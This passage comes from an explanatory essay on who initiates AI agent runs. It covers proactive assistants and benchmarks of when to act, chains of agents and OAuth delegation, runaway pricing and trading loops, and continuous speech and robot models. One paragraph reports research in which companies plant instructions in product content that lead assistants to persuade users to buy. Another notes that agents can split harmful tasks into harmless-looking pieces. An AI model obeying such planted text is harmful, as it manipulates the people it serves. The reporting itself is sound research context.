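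Now suppose the user is showing the same screen to a client. A wanted calendar is worth only 0.7, and an unwanted one is worth 0.1. *B* falls to 0.3, *C* rises to 0.9, and the threshold becomes 0.9 / 1.2, or 75%. With the same email and estimate, LookOut should now do nothing.

Asking the user is often a good compromise between acting and doing nothing. If a question is worth 0.85 when a user at the desk wants help and 0.95 when they don't, doing nothing is best when the probability that they want help is below 10%, asking is best between 10% and 50%, and acting is best above 50%. LookOut also varied how long it waited for an answer, depending on the estimated probability that the user wanted help.

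The rule depends on accurate numbers, and a model that overestimates *p* will interrupt too often even if it follows the rule exactly. The rule also counts only the value to the user, so sending a hundred pushy emails to customers could pass Horvitz's test if the user gained from them.

A system's decision can also go out of date. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, gives the example of a user who mentions having an interview the next day. The assistant plans to send "Good luck" in the morning, but the user then writes that the interview is off. An ordinary timer would send the message anyway. Yang proposes that the system reconsider every planned message just before delivery, since "reaching a scheduled time does not itself authorize delivery". Regular wake-ups would also let the system decide whether to start a new conversation.

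Yang worries that a system free to stay silent might never speak again, and so allows an optional limit on how long it can stay silent. Once the limit passes, the next decision must produce a message, unless a rule such as quiet hours forbids it. The clock then triggers the message, and the model determines only its content.

### Three levels of proactivity

Bui and Evangelopoulos of Google Labs use Horvitz's ideas to sort coding agents into three levels. Reactive agents wait for a developer to ask. Scheduled agents run at set times or on predefined events, and may filter or rank their results. Situation-aware agents watch a continuous stream of events, weigh whether each interruption is worthwhile, and learn from the developer's reactions. Only they meet the full standard for proactivity. A scheduled agent could keep making suggestions at the same time every day even if the developer rejected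 them all.

The table gives their ratings for the five products whose documentation they examined and for a LangChain design for "ambient agents". "No" means they found no description of the feature.

| System | Level | Weighs the cost of interrupting | Treats silence as an explicit choice | Learns from a developer's reactions | Draws on at least three kinds of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
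| Cursor's background agents | Reactive | No | No | No | Partly |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Scheduled | No | No | No | Partly |
| Google's Jules | Scheduled | No | No | No | Partly |
| Claude Code's scheduled tasks | Scheduled | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cursor Automations | Scheduled | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| LangChain's design | Situation-aware | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

All six products could contact developers without waiting for them to open a separate tool. The products' ways to start runs and deliver results had therefore developed faster than their documented ways to judge whether a result was worth delivering.

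Programmers lose time when an alert comes at the wrong moment. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which recovering from an on-screen interruption took 10 to 15 minutes during a bug fix, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. Even at 10 minutes each, six needless alerts would take up an hour. They also cite a system that used feedback to decide how long to delay its code suggestions. Over two months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 4.9% to 18.6%.

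### How well models decide when to act

*PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested a narrow form of this judgment. A model read a user's incoming chats to keep the user's timetable up to date. At each step it could add, change or delete events, or leave the timetable alone. A language model wrote the chats, and people helped check them.

Most models made far too many changes. When nothing needed changing, DeepSeek-V3.2 still changed the timetable in 96.5% of steps and GPT-5.1 in 24.0%, while people never did. GPT-5.1 got the complete timetable right in 26.7% of cases, compared with 90.5% for people. Some mistakes came from taking the wrong point of view. For example, when a user named Jerry said he would no longer attend an event, a model removed his name from the participant list but left the event in his timetable.

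DeepSeek-V3.2 made far fewer needless changes when it was prompted to consider first whether any action was needed. The paper gives two sets of figures, with needless changes falling from 96.5% to 26.5% in one and from 93.4% to 40.8% in the other. The model also missed fewer of the changes that were needed, 8.5% instead of 21.9%. So the overreaction came partly from how the model was prompted, which developers can fix more easily than a lack of ability.

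Even a moderate rate of needless action adds up when a system wakes often. Suppose an assistant checks for news 48 times a day and finds something important twice. If it reports both but also sends an alert after 24% of the other 46 checks, the user gets 13 alerts a day, 11 of them pointless. At 96.5%, the user gets about 46. This is only an illustration, since ProEvent's timetable steps aren't the same as these checks, but it shows why a system that wakes often needs much better judgment than one that wakes occasionally.

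Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of help in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE), using a simulated phone and another model to play the user. In a typical situation, the user has a half-finished shopping list, and a roommate writes that they are out of soap. A good assistant would offer to add soap to the list. The assistant can only look for information, wait, or make a proposal until the user accepts one, and then it can carry out the task.

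Seven models attempted 143 tasks. The best two, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded about 42% of the time. Claude completed 60.8% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts, but only 18.2% in all four. It made proposals in 12.8% of turns, and the simulated user accepted 78.2% of them. GPT-5 made proposals in 28.1% of turns but had a lower success rate, 37.4%.

Many proposals came too early. The assistant could read a whole email while the user had seen only a short notification, so it might suggest a meeting before the user knew what the email was about. With Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, the simulated user looked for more information before deciding on 74.7% of proposals.

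Both experiments used artificial situations and tested models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones. Anthropic, which sells some of the newer models, says they are better at judging when to check in. PARE's scores also depend on execution as well as timing, because a model could make a welcome proposal and then fail to carry it out. This was the main problem for Qwen 3 4B, another small model. The user accepted 63.7% of its proposals, but it succeeded in only 18.5% of attempts.

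Nathani and colleagues required permission because they wanted the user to remain "the sole point of control". The system watches without being prompted, but a person starts every action, as when the bookkeeper clicks to send the payments her assistant has prepared.

A person's approval is a weaker safeguard if an outsider has influenced the proposal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied what happens when a company plants instructions in content about its own product. The instructions could make an otherwise well-behaved assistant promote the product, using what it legitimately knew about the user to persuade them. Simulated users chose the product more often in all three environments tested, although they always made the final decision. No real people took part, so the size of the effect outside the simulation is unknown.

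An assistant that runs only on request can read the same planted text, so the risk remains even when a person starts the run. But someone who asks for advice about a purchase has at least begun thinking about it. A suggestion nobody asked for may reach someone who hasn't compared any options and sees only an offer of help from an assistant they trust.

### What the person who set it up still decides

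People who see a scheduled run as merely a delayed request can compare it to a monthly rent payment. The tenant sets it up once and doesn't approve each payment, but nobody says the bank is acting on its own initiative. The comparison works because the tenant knows the amount, the date and the recipient, and would almost certainly approve each payment if the bank asked.

That suggests testing any run that a person authorized but didn't choose by asking whether they would have requested it at that moment if they'd had the information the system had. They usually would have requested a daily mail summary, except perhaps on holidays. The person has given up the chance to reconsider each morning, but has still decided what will happen and when.

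The person who sets up an event trigger chooses what kind of event starts a run, but other people's actions determine when and how often runs occur. The owner of a code project might welcome automatic reviews of five pull requests a week, but not of 500 that a stranger opens overnight. Filters and hourly caps let the owner specify in advance which runs they would accept.

In a self-paced loop, the person decides on the goal and accepts the limits on the delay. With a prompt such as "tell me if anything needs my attention", they choose little more than the subject. The test is hard to apply here because they asked the system to find things they hadn't thought of, so they can't say beforehand which alerts they would have requested. They can judge afterward whether an alert was useful. Bui and Evangelopoulos's situation-aware agents would use those judgments to change what they do next, which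 gives the person some influence over future runs but not over the current one.

The person may also keep the power to withdraw permission. Ferreira calls a lasting authorization of this kind a mandate, and distinguishes the power to revoke it from the power to shut a system down. When a customer holds the mandate and a company operates the agent, the customer can end the agent's authority to act for them, but only the company can switch the software off if it doesn't stop.

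People can withdraw permission only from runs they remember. A daily summary reminds its owner every day that it was set up. A heartbeat scheduled every 30 minutes runs 17,520 times a year, but if it correctly judges that nothing is urgent, its owner may not hear from it for months. The less often a system sends messages, the easier it is to forget that it still has access to the owner's mail. An occasional message listing the active tasks would remind the owner without interrupting much.

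## Who starts a run when one AI system calls another?

Another AI system can also trigger a run. If one run starts a second, and the second starts a third, they form an invocation chain. There may be several companies between the person whose act began the chain and its last run.

A chain of agents can stay inside one product, as when a lead agent in one of Claude Code's larger workflows divides a job and starts a subagent for each part. Other chains involve agents with different owners. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a hospital's agent that submits the details of a treatment while an insurance company's agent checks whether the patient has coverage. An agent can also start another agent's run without sending it a request. For example, it may save a file or change a price that the second agent is monitoring, and the two owners may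 not know of each other.

### One request, 781 runs

Suppose someone asks a lead agent for a market report. The lead agent starts five subagents, each of these starts five more, and so on down to four levels below the first. The number of runs is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781.

The bottom level accounts for 80% of the runs, so most of them are as far from the person as the chain allows. In Turing's terms, *r* is 5, well above the point at which growth no longer stops by itself. The total stays at 781 only because something stops the chain at the fourth level. A fifth level would bring it to 3,906.

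Chains like this weaken the limit on volume that a human start provides. Forty starts a day with a cap of 200 steps each allowed at most 8,000 steps. If each start leads to 781 runs and the cap applies to each run separately, the daily maximum is

40 × 781 × 200 = 6,248,000.

Mistakes also spread down the chain. If one of the five first-level subagents misinterprets its task, the 155 runs below it may all work on the wrong thing. If an instruction has a 5% chance of going wrong each time one agent passes it to the next, an average of about 116 of the 625 bottom runs (19%) would start from a faulty instruction.

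### A dinner in Leeds, seen from the fish supplier

In an invented example, a manager types this to her company's assistant: "Get us a restaurant in Leeds for 40 people on May 12, under $3,000. Don't commit to anything until I've confirmed the numbers." Five runs later, a supplier's software sets aside 40 portions of salmon. The table traces the chain from that last run back to her.

| Run | What started it | What it has of her request |
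|---|---|---|
| Fish supplier's stock agent | An order from the restaurant's account | 40 portions of salmon by May 11 |
| Restaurant's purchasing agent | A new entry in the restaurant's list of bookings | 40 people, set menu, May 12 |
| Restaurant's booking agent | A message sent with the company's key | The company wants a table for 40 on May 12 |
| Company's booking subagent | An instruction from the lead agent | Reserve a table for 40 on May 12, under $3,000 |
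| Lead agent | The manager's request | Everything she typed |

The manager hasn't confirmed the numbers, but the second run no longer includes her condition because the lead agent left it out when rewriting her request for the subagent. A short instruction often suits an agent with a narrow job, so nothing in the subagent's prompt would have looked wrong.

Her name was missing from the next step, because the subagent contacted the restaurant with a key that the whole company shares. The restaurant can tell which company called, but not which employee or agent was behind the call. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns of a related problem: agents often impersonate their users in ways that outside services can't detect.

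The restaurant's own booking agent adds the booking to a list, and the purchasing agent picks it up later. Because the booking agent wrote the entry, even the company's name may not reach the purchasing agent unless someone designed the list to keep it.

A cycle of messages between agents can hide who started the run. Suppose the supplier is out of salmon, the restaurant's lead agent asks the subagent for another menu, and the subagent's new choice turns out to be unavailable too. After a few rounds, each agent is answering a message from the other, and each one's recent history shows the other starting the exchange. The manager is still the originator, because no person has acted since. Ferreira calls whoever assigns a task the delegator and whoever the agent acts for the principal, and notes that the two may differ in a chain. Here, the lead agent is the subagent's delegator, while the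 manager remains its principal.

### The $23 million book about flies

Two programs can keep triggering each other without exchanging requests. In 2011, a member of biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out what was happening by watching the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price *p* from the price *b* of a rival called bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook reset its own price from profnath's:

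*p* = 0.9983 × *b*

*b* = 1.270589 × *p*

Together, the two steps multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, a rise of about 27% a round. On the second day, both prices were close to $2.8 million, and by evening bordeebook's had risen to $3,536,675.57. Repeating the two steps for eight more rounds gives a price within $100 of the actual peak of $23,698,655.93, reached on April 18. The two rules therefore explain the whole climb, with no one choosing a price along the way.

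Each rule may have made sense by itself. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and priced the book high enough to buy profnath's if an order came in. Sellers didn't need to be programmers to set such rules. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a *Financial Times* report that they could do so in other companies' software, for example to stay $1 below a rival.

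Whether prices keep rising depends on the product of the two multipliers, which neither seller could calculate from its own rule alone. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, prices rise without limit if the other seller's is above about 1.0017. If profnath had used 0.75, the product would have been 0.953 and both prices would have fallen by about 5% a round. Every price followed its seller's rule exactly, so checking price changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the sequence of changes, just as it was in the sequence of emails when the assistant sent 30 in a day.

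On April 19, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Eisen assumed that somebody had finally noticed. If so, one person's change to one price reset both, because bordeebook's program kept multiplying profnath's price by 1.270589. A ceiling in either program would also have limited both prices. If profnath's program had been capped at $500, bordeebook's price would have stopped at about $635.

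Each program's price change triggered the other's next one. The people who had set up the rules at the two companies started the exchange, and they had probably never dealt with each other.

### Credentials that carry the chain

When agents send each other requests, engineers can attach the history of those requests to the credentials. Many online services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to another. For example, a person can let a calendar read an airline itinerary. The calendar receives a token, a piece of data that it presents as proof of permission.

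Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an extension for services that call further services. It allows for impersonation, in which the receiving service can't distinguish the caller from the user. It also allows for delegation, in which the token names both. Each further exchange can add the new caller around the earlier ones, so the Leeds restaurant might receive a token with this content:

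```
subject:          the manager
current actor:    the booking subagent
  earlier actor:  the lead agent
```

This would keep her name in the chain, but the restaurant couldn't use the whole chain to decide on access. The standard requires a service to consider only the subject and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as "informational only". The exchange also doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one, so if the manager withdraws her permission, tokens that other agents have already obtained from it don't automatically stop working.

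South and colleagues build on OAuth with three tokens. The first is an ordinary identity token for the user. The second identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that refers to the other two and sets limits, such as an expiry date. A service can check all three before acting. Payment details would stay with the booking service, which could enforce a spending limit even if the agent ignored it.

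South and colleagues also propose a remedy for rewritten instructions. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes what the user has allowed. The accounting agent replies with a precise version, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. In Leeds, the restaurant's agent might have replied "firm reservation for 40", and the lead agent, which still had the original request, could have caught the missing condition. The method depends on a model translating everyday language correctly, and they left testing that step to future work. They also warn that people may overlook errors in what they approve, and that some limits work only if the other company enforces them.

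Few of these ideas had become common standards by 2026. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth is still designed for cases where a person consents at the time and permission passes only once, from one program to one service. Companies that use it unchanged for agents either let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a broad permanent key, and both destroy accountability. The review also notes that a project at NIST, the US standards agency, and industry guidelines list the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to business adoption.

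Engineers are working out how to record the chain of actors behind a request. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check a chain, which differ in how much of it each service can see. The June version was still a draft. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the actors across several kinds of token. A service that reads a chain still has to trust that whoever issued the latest token copied the earlier part faithfully. A companion proposal by McGuinness, *OAuth Actor Receipts*, would add separately signed evidence for the earlier steps.

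### Identifiers, logs and limits

The kind of identifier Shavit and colleagues suggested can connect runs even when their credentials don't. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes that it point to the agent's developer, deployer and user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) extends the idea to subagents, partly because an agent could split a harmful task into pieces that look harmless separately. An identifier could link those pieces to the agent that created them, which an ordinary OAuth token can't do. But the identifier could also help attackers find particular agents and their users.

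Copies of the same model need different identifiers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each running instance its own identifier and logging every action, handover and intermediate output in the chain. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires such logs. But a single failed handover can leave a gap in them. If all 781 runs in the market-report example should carry the same request number and one first-level subagent fails to pass it on, an investigator loses the link between 155 runs and the person who made the request.

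A limit on depth or spending works even if no one reads the logs. Stopping the market-report chain two levels below the first run leaves 31 runs instead of 781. Keeping all four levels but allowing each run only two subagents also leaves 31. A spending limit has to cover the whole chain. With a limit of $1 per run, 781 runs could still spend $781, whereas a shared budget of $20 caps the total at $20.

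*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys research designs for controls like these. One keeps a history and budget for each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Another uses tokens that an agent can narrow before passing them on, so a subagent never has more permissions than the agent that called it. A third covers agents that serve several people at once. If two managers have authorized the same booking agent and one withdraws, the agent stays available under the other's authorization.

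Such limits are easiest to enforce when one owner runs the whole chain. The fish supplier has no reason to respect a depth limit set by a company it has never heard of. The pricing loop had no chain of credentials to inspect because each program read a public web page, so only a limit inside one of the programs could have stopped the loop.

### Contracts that nobody read

US contract law covered programs that start their own transactions long before language models could make purchases. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, is the model for most state law. South and colleagues counted 49 states that had adopted it. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that a person uses to "initiate an action" or respond to one without human review. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was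 aware of or reviewed" what they did. The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* contains the same rule.

The official comments give the example of a carmaker whose computer sends an order when its information falls within preset limits. The supplier's computer confirms the order and ships the parts. Nobody at either company intended that particular sale, but the comments say the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machines. They call an electronic agent a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They add that programs might one day learn and write new instructions for themselves, and leave courts to interpret the definition to cover such programs.

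Federal law has a similar rule. It covers programs that act without human review "at the time of the action or response", according to OpenJurist's copy of the statute. A contract made by such a program holds as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The statute doesn't explain what makes an action attributable, as the newsletter of the software company TinyFish points out.

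A contract formed by a program doesn't always stand. If a library's purchasing program had bought the fly book on April 18, the lack of a human reviewer wouldn't by itself have voided the sale. The library would have had to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which the state act leaves in place. The act also protects people who make an error while dealing with a program. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 can cancel if the program gave no chance to correct the error, provided they report it promptly, return what they received and haven't benefited from it. This protection covers only a person's own errors, so a buyer whose agent orders 1,000 instead of 100 needs another remedy.

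Air Canada tried to treat its website's chatbot as a separate party, arguing that the airline wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told a customer. It lost because the chatbot was part of the airline's own systems. South and colleagues still consider it uncertain how courts will apply the law on human agents to software that learns or modifies itself.

Contract law often doesn't need to trace a chain of requests to its beginning. The restaurant has one contract with the fish supplier and may have another with the manager's company. The supplier can therefore bill the restaurant for the salmon without finding out who first asked for the dinner.

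### An originator who couldn't have foreseen the run

The manager didn't know the fish supplier existed, and whoever chose the multiplier 1.270589 presumably didn't imagine a book priced at $23 million. Calling these people originators may therefore seem to do no more than label them.

This is correct as far as attention is concerned, because nobody thinks about runs they can't imagine. The 781 runs of the market report may have had a single moment of human thought behind them. A company's report that a person started every chain is little evidence that anyone considered what the chains went on to do.

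Responsibility doesn't require such exact foresight. The person who set bordeebook's rule couldn't have predicted $23,698,655.93, but could have noticed that a rule with no ceiling might produce any price. Nothing in the manager's request, by contrast, suggested that anyone would buy fish. The restaurant's owner could easily have foreseen the order, having set up an agent that orders food for every new booking. In Dretske's terms, the manager's request helped trigger the order, while the owner had arranged for bookings to have that effect.

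The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act takes a similar approach to some transmission errors. If both parties have agreed to use a procedure that detects errors and only one of them uses it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught because, according to the Act's comments, the other party was in the best position to prevent the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises companies to assign accountability in advance, for example to the owner of each system, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive person afterward. The originator may often be the wrong person to hold responsible, but a record of who it was still helps investigators reconstruct what happened.

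An originator may also be unable to stop everything they started. If the manager cancels the dinner at noon, she can stop the lead agent and its subagent, but withdrawing her permission doesn't cancel the salmon order, which was placed under the restaurant's own account. Someone has to call the restaurant, and the supplier couldn't identify whom to call from a log that led only to the manager.

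## What initiation means for robots, controllers and models that run continuously

Each run in the dinner chain had its own trigger, but a machine that works continuously may have only one. Such a machine never pauses, unlike an agent that sleeps between events. If someone switches on a factory robot at 8 in the morning, a single run produces every movement until the shift ends, so the same person started the robot's first command and its millionth.

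### The control loop

Most of these machines use a control loop, which repeats three steps: measure the current state, compare it with a target, and act to reduce the difference. Cruise control measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver chose, and adjusts the throttle. In the simplest version,

correction = *K* × (target − measurement),

where *K* determines how strongly the controller responds. If the target is 100 km/h and a hill slows the car to 96, the throttle opens in proportion to the gap of 4. With a small *K* the car recovers slowly. With a very large one it overshoots, and its speed swings back and forth around the target.

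The faster an error grows without correction, the more often the loop must repeat. A weight on top of a one-meter pole, released one degree from upright, leans about 11 degrees after one second but has barely moved after a hundredth of a second. A two-legged robot tips over in much the same way. At 200 cycles a second, its controller issues 720,000 commands an hour. If a person took half a second to approve each one, the robot would fall during the first few approvals, and approving an hour's commands would take 100 hours.

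### A slow planner and a fast controller

Recent robot models combine a fast loop with slower planning. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a three-level model for humanoid robots. The slowest level interprets the scene and any spoken instructions, and sets goals such as carrying bowls to a counter. The second uses cameras, touch sensors and joint positions to set a target for every joint 200 times a second. The third turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

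In Figure's demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without human intervention. It performed 61 actions and closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. At the stated rates, four minutes of operation requires 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 sets of motor commands. Figure made the video to show its own product and gave no success rate, but the demonstration shows why there can be several sensible answers to who started the robot's activity. A person chose the task, and the planner's output started each stage. The balancing loop was already running, because a humanoid needs constant corrections just to stand still.

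Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, divides the work in a similar way. According to Herald Business' *Google launches Gemini Robotics 2*, one model controls the body, while a reasoning model plans tasks lasting several minutes, corrects mistakes along the way and lets several robots share information.

### Silence as an output

Voice assistants have also moved toward continuous operation. In earlier versions of ChatGPT's voice mode, the language model started only after a small model, called a turn detector, detected that the user had finished speaking, usually from a pause. OpenAI removed this detector from the audio path of its newer system, GPT-Live (Uberti and Malkani, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the new model takes in sound while producing it, and chooses many times a second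 whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. The user taps a button once to begin. Developers can still use explicit turns (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

A continuous speech model produces output at every step, so it stays quiet by outputting silence. Moshi and PersonaPlex, two publicly available speech models, produce one text token for every 80 milliseconds of audio. While they listen, most of these are padding tokens, which stand for no word. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, measured a model's tendency to speak at each moment as

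P(word) = 1 − P(padding) − P(end of padding).

Some systems use different outputs for different reasons to stay silent. In *DuplexCascade* (2026), the model outputs one marker when the user is still speaking and another when the user has probably paused to think.

Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a model that takes in sound and video in 200-millisecond steps. Silence stays in the model's context, which helps it keep track of time. A user can ask how long a one-mile run took, for example, without having set a timer.

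| System | Length of a step | Steps in an hour | Output while it seems to do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' model | 200 ms | 18,000 | Silence |
| Moshi | 80 ms | 45,000 | Padding tokens |
| Helix 02, joint targets | 5 ms | 720,000 | Targets that hold the pose |
| Helix 02, motor commands | 1 ms | 3.6 million | Corrections that keep the robot upright |

Unlike a chatbot between requests, these systems keep computing even when they appear idle.

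### Choosing when to speak

According to Thinking Machines, an ordinary voice assistant asked to count push-ups may agree and then stay silent because it is waiting for a sound. In December 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Live, which offers developers a "proactive video" mode in which the model watches a camera or screen and speaks when something changes. Mediasat's *Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (2026) reports that Aira, a service that connects blind people with trained specialists over live video, is testing a prototype alongside those specialists. Infobae's *Gemini 4 Live está ayudando a usuarios con discapacidad visual* (2026) observes that knowing what to ask is part of the problem for someone who can't see a room. An assistant that only answers questions can't warn its user about an unnoticed cloth on the floor.

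A model that can speak at any time may also speak when nothing prompts it. Nishi (2026), in *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs*, asked Moshi and PersonaPlex for a joke, let them finish, and then gave them five minutes of digital silence. Moshi started talking again in 30% of 40 runs and PersonaPlex in 27.5%. The probability of a word was at most 3.46 × 10⁻¹⁰ just before each new utterance and at least 0.96 one frame later. If it had stayed at the lower value for all 3,750 frames, the chance of any speech would have been about one in a million, so an unlucky draw does not explain the results. Nishi attributes the jump to the model's own earlier output, which it keeps taking in as it runs. This speech had no outside cue, like the turns of the flies in the white drum, but unlike those turns it was a fault.

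Nishi's remedy checks whether the user caused the speech. The software compares the model's predictions for the next token with the user's last words included (*p*) and with those words muted (*q*). If *m* is the average of the two, the difference is

*D* = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*),

where KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. When *D* is small, the user's words made little difference, so the software blocks the speech. In 400 further conversations with each model, every unprompted start had a lower score than every genuine answer, although Nishi used only one spoken request and the background noise of one microphone.

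This filter effectively makes a continuous model query-driven again, and it can block speech that the user wants. In Nishi's example, a user says, "Speak in ten seconds; ignore me until then," and keeps talking. Muting the latest words leaves the earlier request in place, so the filter could suppress the reply. In an assistant like Aira's, a filter that muted only the user's speech could also block a warning about something the camera had just captured.

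Peng and colleagues found that models often stay silent when they should speak. They played models recorded monologues in which only one sentence varied. PersonaPlex started speaking within four seconds in 83% of trials when the speaker paused. It did so in only 16% of trials when the speaker mentioned doing something dangerous, and in 10% after a neutral sentence. When the speaker stopped for ten seconds after the dangerous sentence, PersonaPlex always replied, but only 7% of its replies contained a warning. Larger commercial models may do better. According to Infobae, Gemini 4 Live has the highest reported scores among streaming systems on public tests of when to speak.

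### Stops, limits and switches that someone must hold

Factories had to control machines that run continuously long before language models existed, and their engineers rely on operating limits and emergency stops. An operating limit restricts a machine's speed, force or reach, regardless of its program. An emergency stop halts the machine with one press, and releasing the button doesn't restart it. Cutting the power suddenly can be unsafe, because a humanoid robot that loses power falls over, so many machines brake first and cut the power afterward.

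A hold-to-run switch requires a person's continuous action, so the person has to keep deciding to let the machine run, rather than deciding once as with a start button. A worker teaching a robot arm a new movement often has to stand close to it, holding a control unit with a grip switch. In a common design, the arm can move only while the worker keeps the switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either.

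Limits and stops work best together, because what a machine can do before it stops is roughly

rate × delay.

Robot arms commonly move at no more than 250 millimeters a second while someone is teaching them. The limit reduces how far the arm travels before it stops, and the worker's switch shortens the delay in stopping it. If the worker takes half a second to let go of the switch, the arm travels 12.5 centimeters, plus its braking distance. At two meters a second, it would travel a meter before braking.

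Hold-to-run suits short, risky jobs, but it would save no time on a chore like emptying the dishwasher, because someone would have to hold the switch until the robot finished. For GPT-Live, OpenAI uses automatic safeguards that act while the model is speaking and can steer it toward a safer answer or end the conversation. But Uberti and Malkani note that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate turns, so a server has to divide the continuous speech into messages. The newest message stays provisional because later speech can change its text or which speaker it belongs to.

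### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The trading system at the American firm Knight Capital had a high rate, a long delay and no effective limit. On August 1, 2012, the firm received 212 small, ordinary customer orders, which its software turned into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US financial regulator, explains how this happened. Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Old code in the router had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using that code in 2003, moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005, and never retested the old code. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody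 checked. The new code used a flag that had activated the old code. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, the old code ran without its stopping condition.

This was a control loop without a measurement, since the router kept sending orders with no record of how much it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

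Knight needed a limit on its trading or a quick way to stop it. Requiring a person to start every run wouldn't have helped, because each of the 212 orders was legitimate. Trades went through at nearly 1,500 a second, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account at the market open, but their monitoring tool raised no alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these grew at a steady rate, an automatic $2 million limit would have taken effect within a second.

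Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Its staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code then began running there too. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

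### A robot that picks out pills

Safety in continuous systems has come from limits and the ability to stop them, and almost none of it from having a human start each action. Limits don't require engineers to list every possible action. A factory arm can follow countless paths, but caps on speed and force apply to all of them, and much of the harm an arm can do depends on how fast it moves and how hard it pushes. Similarly, a cap on Knight Capital's total position would have limited its losses even though nobody predicted that old code would start running.

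This approach is less effective when harm depends on what an action means. Figure also shows Helix 02 picking a single pill out of a medicine organizer. A robot that picked the wrong pill would stay within every limit on speed, force and reach. A stop button would help only if someone noticed the mistake before the patient swallowed the pill.

Developers therefore also test the model's judgment. According to Herald Business, Google's Asimov-Agentic benchmark measures whether a robot's model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible before attempting it, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. These abilities are useful, but they don't replace limits such as a force cap, which works whatever the model outputs. A refusal depends on the model recognizing the danger, and the speech models that Peng and colleagues tested usually failed to warn about dangers the speaker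 had just described.

Designers can still require a person's approval for certain kinds of action, as with the bookkeeper's payments. In Antigravity, Google's platform for coding with AI agents, developers can approve routine steps by voice, but Mediasat reports that high-impact actions need a click. A household could let a robot fetch the medicine box but have a person choose the pill.

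## How much of AI systems' activity people start

Before people are required to start more of what AI systems do, it helps to know how much they already start. There is no single figure, because the share depends on the unit of activity counted.

Suppose a developer types 40 prompts to a coding agent in one workday, and the agent makes 1,000 tool calls in response. The developer also has an assistant with a heartbeat timer that runs it every half hour, or 48 times a day. It makes five tool calls each time, or 240 in all. The developer started 40 of the 88 runs, or 45%, but 1,000 of the 1,240 tool calls, or 81%, trace to a prompt typed that day. The share is zero if only tool calls the developer chose individually are counted.

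The developer's share of runs can also change while the developer's work stays the same. If the heartbeat fires every ten minutes instead, it starts 144 runs a day, and the developer's share falls to 22%.

The table shows four measures of the original day, assuming that each wake-up takes a minute and that the developer set up the heartbeat in March.

| Measure | What it counts | The developer's day |
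|---|---|---|
| Share of runs started by a person | Runs that began with a request at that moment, out of all runs | 45% |
| Actions per human start | Tool calls that follow from one request | 25 |
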